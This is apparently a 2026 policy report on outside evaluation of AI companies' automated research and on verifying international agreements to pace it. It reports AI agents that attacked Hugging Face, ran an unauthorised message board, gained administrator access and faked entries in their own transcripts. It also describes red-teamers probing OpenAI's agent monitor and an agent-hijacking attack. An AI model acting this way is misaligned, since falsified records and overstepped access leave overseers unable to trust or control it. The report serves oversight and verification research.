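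Ajeya Cotra of METR went further than her colleagues' report. She wrote that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own policy, in a post quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own assessment in the following weeks, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Judging whether a company has crossed a threshold requires this kind of argument between the company and someone who has seen its data, and so far that has happened only because Anthropic invited METR in.

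Evaluators also need to talk to people who can explain a company's records. For a review of a 2025 Anthropic risk report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI's written answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its test results weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A company can lie on a checklist, but making a specific false statement in writing is much riskier for the company than being vague or silent.

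Outsiders can test whether people or monitors catch bad behaviour by trying to get past them. Two researchers, one each from the AI safety non-profits METR and Redwood Research, spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to watch its agents. METR reported in October 2026 that they had found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March.

A company's claim that it has reported every incident is the hardest to check, because an evaluator doesn't know what to look for. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said 80 incidents showed a "loss of control". An evaluator with access to OpenAI's internal list of incidents could find out how many of the 80 were on it, and when the company told anyone about them. If an incident never reached the list, the best source is often an employee who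 saw it.

Employees need protection to report problems, and recent events at OpenAI have probably discouraged them from doing so. In October the company fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputes this account. Whoever is right, a researcher deciding whether to mention a problem to an evaluator now has to consider that she might lose her job. A government institute could offer a reporting channel outside the company's control, but only a law could protect the people who used it.

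### Six days inside OpenAI

The best-documented outside investigation so far followed the attack on Hugging Face. According to The Decoder, METR had proposed in July that outsiders trace such incidents back to the training runs that caused them, which it expected could take weeks or months. The investigators, two METR employees and one from Redwood, had six days on OpenAI's premises. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their method in unusual detail.

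OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit at the end of July. The investigators received messages from the agents' unauthorised board and about 285 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. OpenAI had picked these transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a sample helps investigators learn how an attack worked, but it is a poor guide to how many agents took part because it leaves out those that did nothing suspicious.

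The investigators pointed out these limits, and OpenAI invited them back twice in August. By the last visit they had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. They had also spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. The later visits changed their report considerably, which suggests that a report based only on the first two days would have been misleading.

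They then tested whether the records were complete by drawing 100 messages at random and trying to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. Because many transcripts had gaps, the dataset contained a little over 90% of all activity on the board.

The investigators could not assume that the agents had left the records unaltered. Over 7% of the transcripts contained faked entries, in which an agent had made it look as though it had run a different command. The fakes they found were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI had copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents are known to have had administrator access to the system that stored it. Wijk and colleagues thought it unlikely that agents had altered the board but could not rule it out.

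Most transcripts were too long for three people to read, often millions of tokens each, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of the same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. The AI analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, often missed the main point and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One overlooked a large amount of data for a draft chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to protect its copies, but weren't confident they would have caught it.

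The investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had shut it down and blocked access to it. They could request data but not search OpenAI's systems themselves. Their agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would help. As a result, the report covers the agents' actions well but contains little about how to prevent them from happening again.

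OpenAI could also redact any non-public information beyond the terms of the engagement, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators stated that no redaction had removed anything important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They also admitted that while drafting they had kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again. An institute without legal powers would face the same pressure because it would also depend on companies' goodwill.

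### How much does a sample show?

Nobody can read everything that a company's agents do, but an evaluator can learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose that 0.1% of agent actions break a rule, such as changing a scoring program without permission. The chance that a random sample of 3,000 actions contains no violations is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the chance that it contains at least one is about 95%. At two minutes per action, one person could read the sample in 100 hours.

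This works only if the records are complete and readers can recognise a violation. If readers recognise only half of the violations they see, the chance of finding one falls to about 78%, and they must read 6,000 actions to restore it to 95%. If agents have deleted every record that shows a violation, readers will find none, however many of the remaining records they sample.

How the evaluator draws the sample also matters. Suppose that all the violations occur in 1% of agent runs, where one action in ten breaks a rule. The overall rate is still 0.1%. If the evaluator reads 100 actions from each of 30 runs, she has only about a 26% chance of including a run with violations. She would be much more likely to find a violation if she read one action from each of 3,000 runs. However, single actions are hard to interpret, as Wijk and colleagues found when they tried to read the agents' messages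 without the surrounding context.

An evaluator who knows where harm is likely needs to check far fewer actions. If 0.1% of all actions are violations, and half of those violations occur in the 1% of actions that touch the code that trains the next model, then 5% of the actions touching that code are violations. A random sample of 60 of them would include at least one violation with about 95% probability. For automated research, that code seems the right place to start, together with a smaller sample of everything else in case the evaluator has guessed wrong about where to look.

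Finding one violation disproves the company's claim to have none, but is little help in estimating how common violations are. Three violations in a sample of 3,000 actions would be consistent with a true rate from about 0.02% to 0.3%. If the company's agents took ten million actions a day, that would be between about 2,000 and 30,000 violations daily.

### Evaluators who stay

An investigator who arrives after an incident has to rely on whatever records still exist, whereas embedded evaluators are supposed to be there beforehand. Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match him, with "employee-like access", but the two companies have since acted quite differently.

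Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The six remain METR employees and cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff may otherwise talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk.

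METR decides what to publish about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic cannot veto a report, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. This matters because an evaluator who can't mention a redaction may leave readers thinking she saw nothing worrying.

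METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but can still publish without Anthropic's approval. Those in the lowest tier need its permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report in this lowest tier.

Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies complicate the arrangement. Under its standard policy, METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Anthropic pays another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant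 business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's own four conditions for an evaluator are expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish and financial independence, and Accenture doesn't obviously meet the last.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. The table summarises the terms quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
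|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; needs OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof to publish what staff say |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run; a second assessment still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
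| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

This is serious work, and Apollo will look at whether models have tried to subvert OpenAI's control during internal use, which is highly relevant to automated research. But the assessors have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which would expose the people whose reports an evaluator most needs.

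OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that each assessor has different terms and that OpenAI has the final say on much of what they examine. Mowshowitz makes a criticism that is more important for a guideline, which is that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. The assessors also aren't tasked with measuring how much of OpenAI's research is done by AI.

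Six people are also too few for a full audit. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but Krell notes that banks get whole teams with rotating staff and decades of practice. A small team can still check specific claims well, since six people could read the sample of 3,000 actions in a little over two days. They would need to be free to choose the claim and draw the sample themselves, which OpenAI's agreements allow only within an agreed scope.

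### How the institutes could share the work

None of the embedded evaluators announced so far is a government institute. Institutes could send their own staff, or they could rely on organisations like METR and ask for their full findings. Anthropic redacted METR's study on the grounds that the details might help other developers. That reason hardly applies to a government institute that builds no models and can keep the details confidential. Institutes could therefore reasonably request a confidential version, which would be little burden for Anthropic.

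Software is the easiest thing for institutes to share. UK AISI says it has released many of its testing tools, including Inspect, for anyone to use. If institutes and companies stored agents' records in one format, an institute in Singapore could write a search for faked commands and one in Canada could run it the same day. Sharing software raises few secrecy problems, because the test questions and records can stay private. But a bug in a shared tool affects everyone who uses it, so institutes should occasionally repeat an important result with different software.

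Analysing the records is much more expensive than collecting them. METR's team used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits in six days. At that rate, 250 working days would cost nearly $17 million, more than the annual budget of Canada's institute. Few members could pay for a permanent team of this kind alone, but they could fund one jointly. If they also paid for the computing, they wouldn't depend on free credits that companies can withdraw. It would help to run the analysis on a different company's model, or on an open one, so that no model is used to evaluate copies of itself.

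Some evidence is too sensitive to send abroad. An institute could instead provide a secure room where visiting experts read a company's records on machines that prevent copying. Even careful organisations attract attackers. In 2026 someone stole one of METR's keys for using public models, and attackers later probed its systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive in either case. One or two well-guarded rooms would be cheaper and safer than ten, but the host government would control who gets in. The US government is the obvious host for American companies' records, but it is also the most likely to keep others out.

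Exchanging security-cleared staff could get around part of this problem. A British engineer on loan to the US institute could examine a model that the White House wouldn't let the UK test, without sending any data to the UK. She would have to follow American rules about what she told her colleagues at home, but she could still assure them that a test had taken place and that the method was sound. The June export controls on Anthropic's models show how quickly such an arrangement could end.

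Specialisation would make better use of scarce experts. In 2025 the US institute found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. The institute first thought that OpenAI's other protections made the flaws useless to an attacker. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). A generalist team would probably have stopped at the first conclusion. For automated research, one institute could become expert in agents' records and another in accounts of computing power. At least two institutes should be able to do each job. Otherwise, a company could prevent the whole Network from carrying out a check by refusing access to one member. Anthropic's withholding of Mythos 5.1 from the UK illustrates this risk.

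Institutes would save the most effort by accepting one another's results. If ten institutes each inspected four companies, they would make 40 visits, and the companies could reasonably object. METR has shown that one team can cover several companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI within a single month in early 2026, with access to each company's strongest internal models at the time. Using the same process everywhere also makes it easier to compare companies.

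Since the 1980s, members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, have accepted chemical safety data from one another's laboratories if the laboratory used agreed methods and submits to inspections. Each country still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical. AI institutes are further from such an arrangement than they may seem, because they lack agreed methods for nearly everything discussed here, including deciding what access an evaluator needs. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for external evaluators without specifying what that means. They propose a common way to describe kinds and levels of access, which the Network could adopt without new laws.

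Governments would also have to trust each other's institutes. The US institute has a mandate to protect American companies from foreign regulation, so a British or Australian minister might doubt a reassuring report from it. Institutes could let a partner choose a few results at random and reproduce them from the original records. That would reveal more than sharing only the conclusions, but far less than giving every member full access.

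All of these arrangements still depend on companies agreeing to give access, at least where no law compels them to. Institutes can discourage refusals by recording them. METR puts a statement about redactions at the top of its reports, and in October it proposed that evaluators should also disclose limits on their access. If every institute used the same format to list what it had requested from each company and what it had received, a parliament or an investor could easily see which companies had allowed random sampling of their agents' work.

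## How could rival countries verify an agreement on automated AI research?

When one institute relies on an ally's audit, both governments usually want the audit to be honest. A treaty between the United States and China couldn't depend on that shared interest, because either government might be running a forbidden project itself, and could order its companies to lie and its institute to ignore the violation. In the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) therefore look for methods that would work even against a state determined to hide what it is doing.

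China also has no equivalent of METR's arrangement at Anthropic. A non-binding Chinese government framework lists recursive self-improvement as a risk and recommends that developers check safety during training. Chinese rules don't give an outside evaluator a continuing role inside a developer, according to the Indian Express article *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*.

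Sending foreign inspectors creates a different problem, because they work for a rival. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a proposed ban on nuclear tests, and the US wanted seven. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* explains that seismographs couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to visit the site, and every visit was also a chance to spy. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. An inspector in an AI data centre could learn even more, because anyone who copies a model's weights has the model itself.

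### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

More than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Pacing means controlling how fast the most capable systems advance, which could include a pause.

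The letter argues that society may need to buy time if automated research makes AI progress too fast to understand or control, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down now. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces the text and some early statistics in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. About 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and Google DeepMind, though the staff numbers are rough figures from LinkedIn. Dario Amodei and Jakub Pachocki signed, and both of their companies endorsed the letter. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026).

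Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed the letter, mentioned one difficulty, which is that competitors who agreed to slow down might break antitrust law. That is a good reason to involve a government. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thought the letter much too soft. He doubted that the security measures and oversight it mentions would help once recursive self-improvement had really begun. But his criticism is about how to use the time gained by slowing down, and a government that shared his view would need the same tools to gain that time.

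### What would an agreement limit?

An agreement could limit the computing power used for automated research, require people to stay involved, or restrict how fast new models improve, but each limit has an obvious workaround.

| Limit | What inspectors would check | How to get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for automated research | Which chips run research agents and their experiments | Describe the work as a service for customers |
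| Human involvement | Whether a person approved each experiment or change | Have someone approve everything without reading it |
| Pace of new models | How much better each model does on agreed tests | Hide the strongest model, or make it underperform |

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) suggests that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period. It also suggests requiring safety measures, such as robust monitoring of automated research, before a company can continue development or deployment. A limit on the pace of improvement most directly addresses what worries people, but it's hard to enforce with tests alone. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) points out that an unexplained jump in a model's scores could only prompt an investigation, because nobody can yet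 reliably predict how capable a given amount of training will make a model.

Human involvement in AI research is probably the worst basis for a treaty between rivals. A digital signature can prove that someone's key was used to approve an experiment, but not that a person thought about it. Computing power is a better basis because it requires chips, buildings and electricity, which inspectors can at least look for.

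War on the Rocks considers a less ambitious agreement, in which each country declares its large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, with no cap on what either may build. This would give both sides warning and make surprises less damaging. It wouldn't slow either country down, but governments might accept it sooner, and they would learn whether the monitoring worked before they had to rely on it for anything more important.

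### Why each side would be tempted to cheat

A simple game shows how good verification would have to be. Two countries, A and B, each decide whether to pace their research or race ahead, and the table gives what each choice is worth to them.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A paces | 3 each | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A races | A gets 4, B gets 0 | 1 each |

Suppose two rival countries, A and B, each choose whether to race or pace their automated AI research. A gets a higher payoff by racing, whether B paces (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both paced. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a term that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies to the AI companies.

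Suppose that the countries agree to pace, and that inspectors catch a cheater with probability d, after which both countries race. A cheater gets 1 if caught and 4 otherwise, or 4 − 3d on average. A country that paces gets 3, so pacing is better when 3 > 4 − 3d, or when d is above one third. On these numbers, cheating could be worse than pacing on average even if inspectors missed most violations.

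But the answer depends heavily on the payoff from racing alone. If the payoff were 5, d would have to be above one half. If it were 13, because a lead in AI proved decisive and permanent, d would have to be above five sixths. War on the Rocks similarly argues that a country confident of such a lead would have little reason to join a warning agreement.

The timing of detection matters just as much. The game assumes that inspectors catch the cheater before it gains anything. If the cheater had gained enough of an advantage to make the resulting race worth 2.5 to it instead of 1, d would have to be above two thirds. Automated research could shorten the time available for catching a cheater. If inspectors had a 10% chance each month of noticing a secret project, they would have a 72% chance of noticing it before it produced an advantage if that took a year, but only a 27% chance if it took three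 months.

False alarms also raise the required value of d. If an honest country had a 25% chance of being wrongly accused, and the agreement then collapsed, pacing would be worth only 2.5 on average and d would have to be above one half. Inspectors could catch more cheats by treating every anomaly as a violation, but that might destroy an agreement that both sides were keeping.

The game may also exaggerate the temptation to cheat, because it assumes that winning the race is good for the winner. Paul Christiano, who headed safety at the US institute from 2024 to 2026, thinks that if people built AI as fast and easily as they could, the chance of AI systems taking over would be something like 50%. If racing alone had a 50% chance of ending in disaster, worth 0, its average value would fall from 4 to 2. Neither country would then want to cheat on a partner that was pacing. Each would still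 race if it expected the other to, so verification would mainly serve to reassure each country that the other was pacing. Much of the disagreement about whether a treaty is possible therefore comes from differing views on how dangerous AI is.

### Counting chips and inspecting data centres

A count of AI chips would start at the factories. Scher notes that only a handful of companies make the most advanced chips, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and China's SMIC. Inspectors could record each chip as it left the factory and check later that it was still where its owner said. This requires good record-keeping but little new technology. Chips that companies have already sold are much harder to account for. If a country had a million chips and the count was off by 1%, 10,000 chips could be in a secret data centre. A government could also make chips in an undeclared factory.

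The most familiar method is inspecting data centres, and satellites can help find the large ones. Existing treaties offer models for these inspections. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can go to any facility in a member country at short notice, and the country has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this power, which suggests that a legal right to inspect may have little value if exercising it would cause a diplomatic crisis.

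An inspector in a data centre can count the chips and see whether they are running, but not what they are computing. A country could also spread its chips across many small sites so that none looked worth inspecting.

### Devices on and beside the chips

Some of the missing information could come from the chips. Many already have security features that allow only approved software to start, or that run programs in a protected area other software can't read. A chip with these features could keep a signed log of its work that inspectors could analyse. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes software from a start-up, Lucid Computing, that would run in the protected area and give yes-or-no answers to questions such as whether the chip is training a model.

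Baker and colleagues think such features could eventually give the most complete view of what chips are doing, but they warn of unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges. Some existing chips might also need replacing. An owner who got past the protection, or a manufacturer that had built in a secret way to control the chip, could make it sign a false log. China has reason to worry about the manufacturer. According to Free Times, Nvidia faced a rebuke in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking AI chips and disabling them remotely.

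Separate devices beside the chips avoid part of this problem, because experts from both countries can take one apart before anyone installs it. One such device, a network tap, reads the data that chips send each other and checks it against the work the owner has declared. Engineers could add some taps to existing data centres, but the strongest versions need redesigned hardware. A tap can also miss work that fits inside a single machine.

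Power meters and similar sensors give a cruder check. Engineers estimate how much electricity the declared work should use, and a large excess suggests the chips are also doing something else. But if the estimate for a centre with 100,000 chips could be wrong by 2%, the work of 2,000 chips could go unnoticed.

### Checking a workload without reading it

A developer can prove some things about a training run without giving its model to a rival. It keeps the code, the data and regular snapshots of the model's weights. A checker randomly picks a stretch of training between two snapshots, repeats it on a small cluster of machines that both sides trust, and compares the result with the later snapshot. The cluster reports only whether they match. If the developer had falsified 1% of 10,000 stretches, the checker would have a 95% chance of catching at least one by repeating 300, which would take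 about 3% of the original computing power.

Free Times reports that another company, Amodo Design, is working on a version of this method to check whether a data centre is running an approved model or training a new one. One technical problem is that computers can get slightly different results from the same calculation, so the checker has to tolerate small mismatches, and a cheater could try to hide something within that tolerance. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such tests as an open research problem. Repeating the declared work also can't reveal a data centre that its owner never declared.

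In their 2025 paper, Baker and colleagues concluded that states could eventually be confident in verification of large-scale AI, but could probably get around the technical methods until research had made substantial progress. More recent evidence hasn't changed this much. In *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (2026), David (in Somerville), who isn't an expert and used AI heavily for the post, writes that the tools still aren't ready. He concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, and that the main benefit of better tools would be to allow the centres to run again. Countries that could prove their chips were only serving customers would have much less to lose from an agreement.

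### People who talk

The methods that are ready now depend on people. Employees can report violations, inspectors can interview researchers, and intelligence agencies can look for unusual hiring or chip purchases. Scher thinks whistleblowers and intelligence would probably be the most effective ways to find secret projects. He suggests offering asylum to informants' families and paying informants, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. The commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

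Nobody knows how well human sources would work for AI. A state can choose loyal staff for a secret project and threaten those who talk, but human sources can still help where devices are weakest. As Baker and colleagues point out, a country that wants to cheat will choose the method its rival is least likely to detect. If inspectors had a 90% chance of catching a false report about declared chips but a 10% chance of finding a secret data centre, the country would build the data centre, and d in the game above would be 10%. An informant might raise that number, but a better device on the declared chips wouldn't.

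### Why research is harder to verify than a training run

Researchers designed most of the technical methods for large training runs. A frontier run occupies thousands of chips for months, whereas automated research can consist of many agents writing code and running experiments that use only a few chips each. Scher cites a study by Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind the AI models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of these innovations needed less computing capacity than eight Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, or around 10²¹ operations in total, which eight H100s could perform in about four days. Scher knows of no method that could find every cluster of this size in the world.

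Baker and colleagues exclude small-scale computing from their analysis because checking it would mean intruding on universities, small companies and perhaps people's own computers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and others, sets a threshold of about 10²² operations, high enough that hobbyists wouldn't cross it by accident. This threshold is ten times the total in Barnett's finding, so many important experiments would fall below it.

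A limit on final training runs would miss much of the AI research done even at the largest companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites an Epoch AI analysis that found most of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 went to experiments.

The same chips that serve customers can run research agents. A company might use 90,000 chips for customers and 10,000 for its own agents. If it moved 10,000 of the customer chips to research, it would double its research capacity while cutting its service to customers by only 11%. A power meter would show hardly any difference, because an agent that writes training code for the company uses a chip in much the same way as one that writes an app for a customer.

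*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines limits on how fast chips can exchange data, among other methods. Such limits might barely affect automated research, even if they worked well against a secret training run. Slow connections between groups of chips would make it hard to train one very large model, while still letting each group answer customers' questions. But each group could also run research agents and small experiments.

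Someone would have to examine the content to tell research from customer service. Scher suggests automated classifiers that read every prompt and answer and flag forbidden research. Companies already use classifiers to block some kinds of misuse, so they could probably add another category easily. Proving to a rival that the classifiers covered every chip would be much harder. Users could also disguise the work, for instance by breaking it into harmless-looking pieces, and many customers would object to a treaty that required a machine to read their messages.

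One important reason for optimism is that, as Scher notes, many ideas work well at a small scale but fail at a large one. Researchers on a secret project would therefore eventually want to test their best ideas on a big cluster. Inspectors could review the code for every large run and look for undeclared new methods. This wouldn't stop the secret research, but it would make the results harder to use. The protection would weaken if a country had a large secret data centre, or if its AI became good at using small experiments to predict what would work in large ones.

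Automation also removes potential witnesses. If 500 people work on a secret project and each has a 0.1% chance per year of reporting it, there is about a 39% chance that at least one will do so within a year. That alone would be enough to deter cheating in the original game. If AI agents do most of the work and only 20 people know about the project, the chance falls to 2%. Whistleblowing, the method most ready today, could therefore fail when countries need it most. This is a strong reason to negotiate before research is fully automated.

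### The case against pacing

Opponents most often argue that slowing down would give up a lead. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a US slowdown could hand the advantage to China, Free Times reports. This is a good argument against slowing down alone, but a weaker one against an agreement that slows both countries. It still applies if, for example, the US expects to win an open race and values that outcome at 3.5, but values a perfectly verified agreement at only 3. Better inspections couldn't change its preference for racing, but evidence that the race was more dangerous than it believed might.

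The more serious objection to the agreement itself is that countries could cheat. A bad agreement could restrain the country whose press, courts and employees expose violations, while a more secretive government carried on. According to Free Times, the US government says that verification tools aren't mature enough to support an international treaty. The evidence supports this view for limits on automated research. The tools' immaturity is also a reason to build them, which is all the open letter calls for.

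Chan and colleagues write that an intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and other benefits forward by years or decades, so people who would have lived to receive them may die during a pause. An agreement could reduce this harm by letting companies keep using the models they already have and by allowing research on medicine or safety to continue. But each exemption gives cheaters another way to disguise forbidden work.

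Governments could also abuse the powers that verification gives them. Chan and colleagues give the example of a government that slows down every company except its favourite. Scher warns that governments could use the same tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Fist and colleagues want faster progress on verification technology but aren't certain that the benefits of pacing would outweigh such downsides. Their position seems reasonable, because verification research costs little compared with the harm a bad treaty or an uncontrolled race could do, and a country can fund it without first deciding whether to pace.

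### What the institutes could build and test

Baker and colleagues suggest that national AI institutes could fund verification research and partner in pilot programmes. They also suggest a contest run by NIST in which teams try to defeat the proposed methods. The institutes are well suited to this work because they already handle confidential material from AI companies and have experience getting around safeguards.

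Rival countries could begin by testing verification methods on a cluster of a few hundred chips that belongs to one of them. Engineers would install taps and power meters, run a mixture of customer service and research agents, and see whether they could tell the two apart from the readings. An institute would learn more from this than from another experiment on large training runs, because the methods seem weakest at making this distinction.

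A tool that only American allies had tested would do little to persuade China, which isn't a member of the Network. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) discusses how the two countries could develop methods that both trust. One way would be to publish the design of a device and let each country build its own copy and attack the other's. Specialists on both sides would need a regular point of contact. Washington and Beijing have agreed to set up an AI incident channel, and the analyst Paul Triolo suggests that technical staff for it could work through existing safety institutions, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The same people could compare results on verification.

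Secrecy will limit how much the institutes can share. If one finds a way to fool a power meter, for example, sharing the method could help a cheater. War on the Rocks adds that better AI analysis helps inspectors catch violations but also helps them infer secrets that the agreement wasn't meant to reveal. Pilot tests should therefore measure both how well a device detects violations and how much secret information it exposes. For example, a separate team could try to reconstruct as much as possible about the models from the inspectors' data.

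Institutes could also estimate d, the detection probability on which the argument depends. Two members could stage an exercise in which one hides forbidden research on a monitored cluster and the other tries to find it. If the inspectors found 12 of 20 staged violations, they would estimate d at 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 36% to 81%. Even the lower end would be just above the one third that the simplest version of the game requires. The exercise would cover only declared chips, so intelligence agencies would still have to estimate the chance of finding a secret data centre.

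## What have governments agreed to, and where do they disagree?

Governments made several statements and deals about AI between September and November 2026, but none legally requires anyone to limit automated AI research. Britain's proposed "Manchester Compact" is the only one known to mention recursive self-improvement, and the only one that gives a national institute a specific job.

| Text | Who backs it | What it commits them to | Automated AI research | Work for the institutes |
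|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carolina Principles, 2 September | G20 ministers | Nothing binding | No mention | None |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, 21 September | Leaders and ministers from 20 countries, and the European Commission | Nothing binding | No mention | None by name |
| US–China dialogue, late September | The US and China | Talks and a channel for reporting incidents | None in the published summaries | None announced |
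| White House accord, 29 September | The US government and six companies | Voluntary controls and audits | Not among the main reported terms | Not among the main reported terms |
| Manchester Compact, 30 November | Proposed by the UK | Nothing yet | Names recursive self-improvement | UK AISI writes draft standards |

### Light rules

Technology ministers from the G20, whose members include the US, China and the EU, agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026). Under the principles, governments should use their existing rules for each sector and write new ones only for problems that existing law can't adequately address. They should also consider what people lose when a useful technology is delayed. Each country applies the principles flexibly and keeps control of its own policy.

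The principles never mention AI by name and don't go as far as calling on countries to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for it, although Business Standard reported that they do. Australia could set up its planned regulator and still claim to follow them. A narrow rule on automated research would fit them too. No sector regulator is responsible for what happens when an AI company uses an unreleased model to train the next one, and the principles allow new rules for this kind of gap.

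In a longer statement from the same meeting, the G20 (2026) ministers encouraged members to "advance measurement science for AI", which is close to what the Network does. They also affirmed that consumers will determine, through free competition, which AI models best meet their needs. Such competition has little effect on a model that a company keeps for its own research, because that model has no consumers.

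China and Russia endorsed the principles along with America's allies. South Africa probably had no say, since the US had announced in December 2025 that it would not invite the South African government to any meeting during its G20 presidency (Martí Noticias, *Estados Unidos excluye a Sudáfrica del G20 y redefine prioridades globales*).

The US has taken a similarly light approach at home. On 29 September, Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes its main terms as internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, so companies can ignore it without breaking the law. It also gives other countries no right to see what the auditors find.

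### Common controls

Three weeks after Chapel Hill, a different group of governments asked for much more. The presidents and prime ministers who signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) made three requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
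- Governments should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

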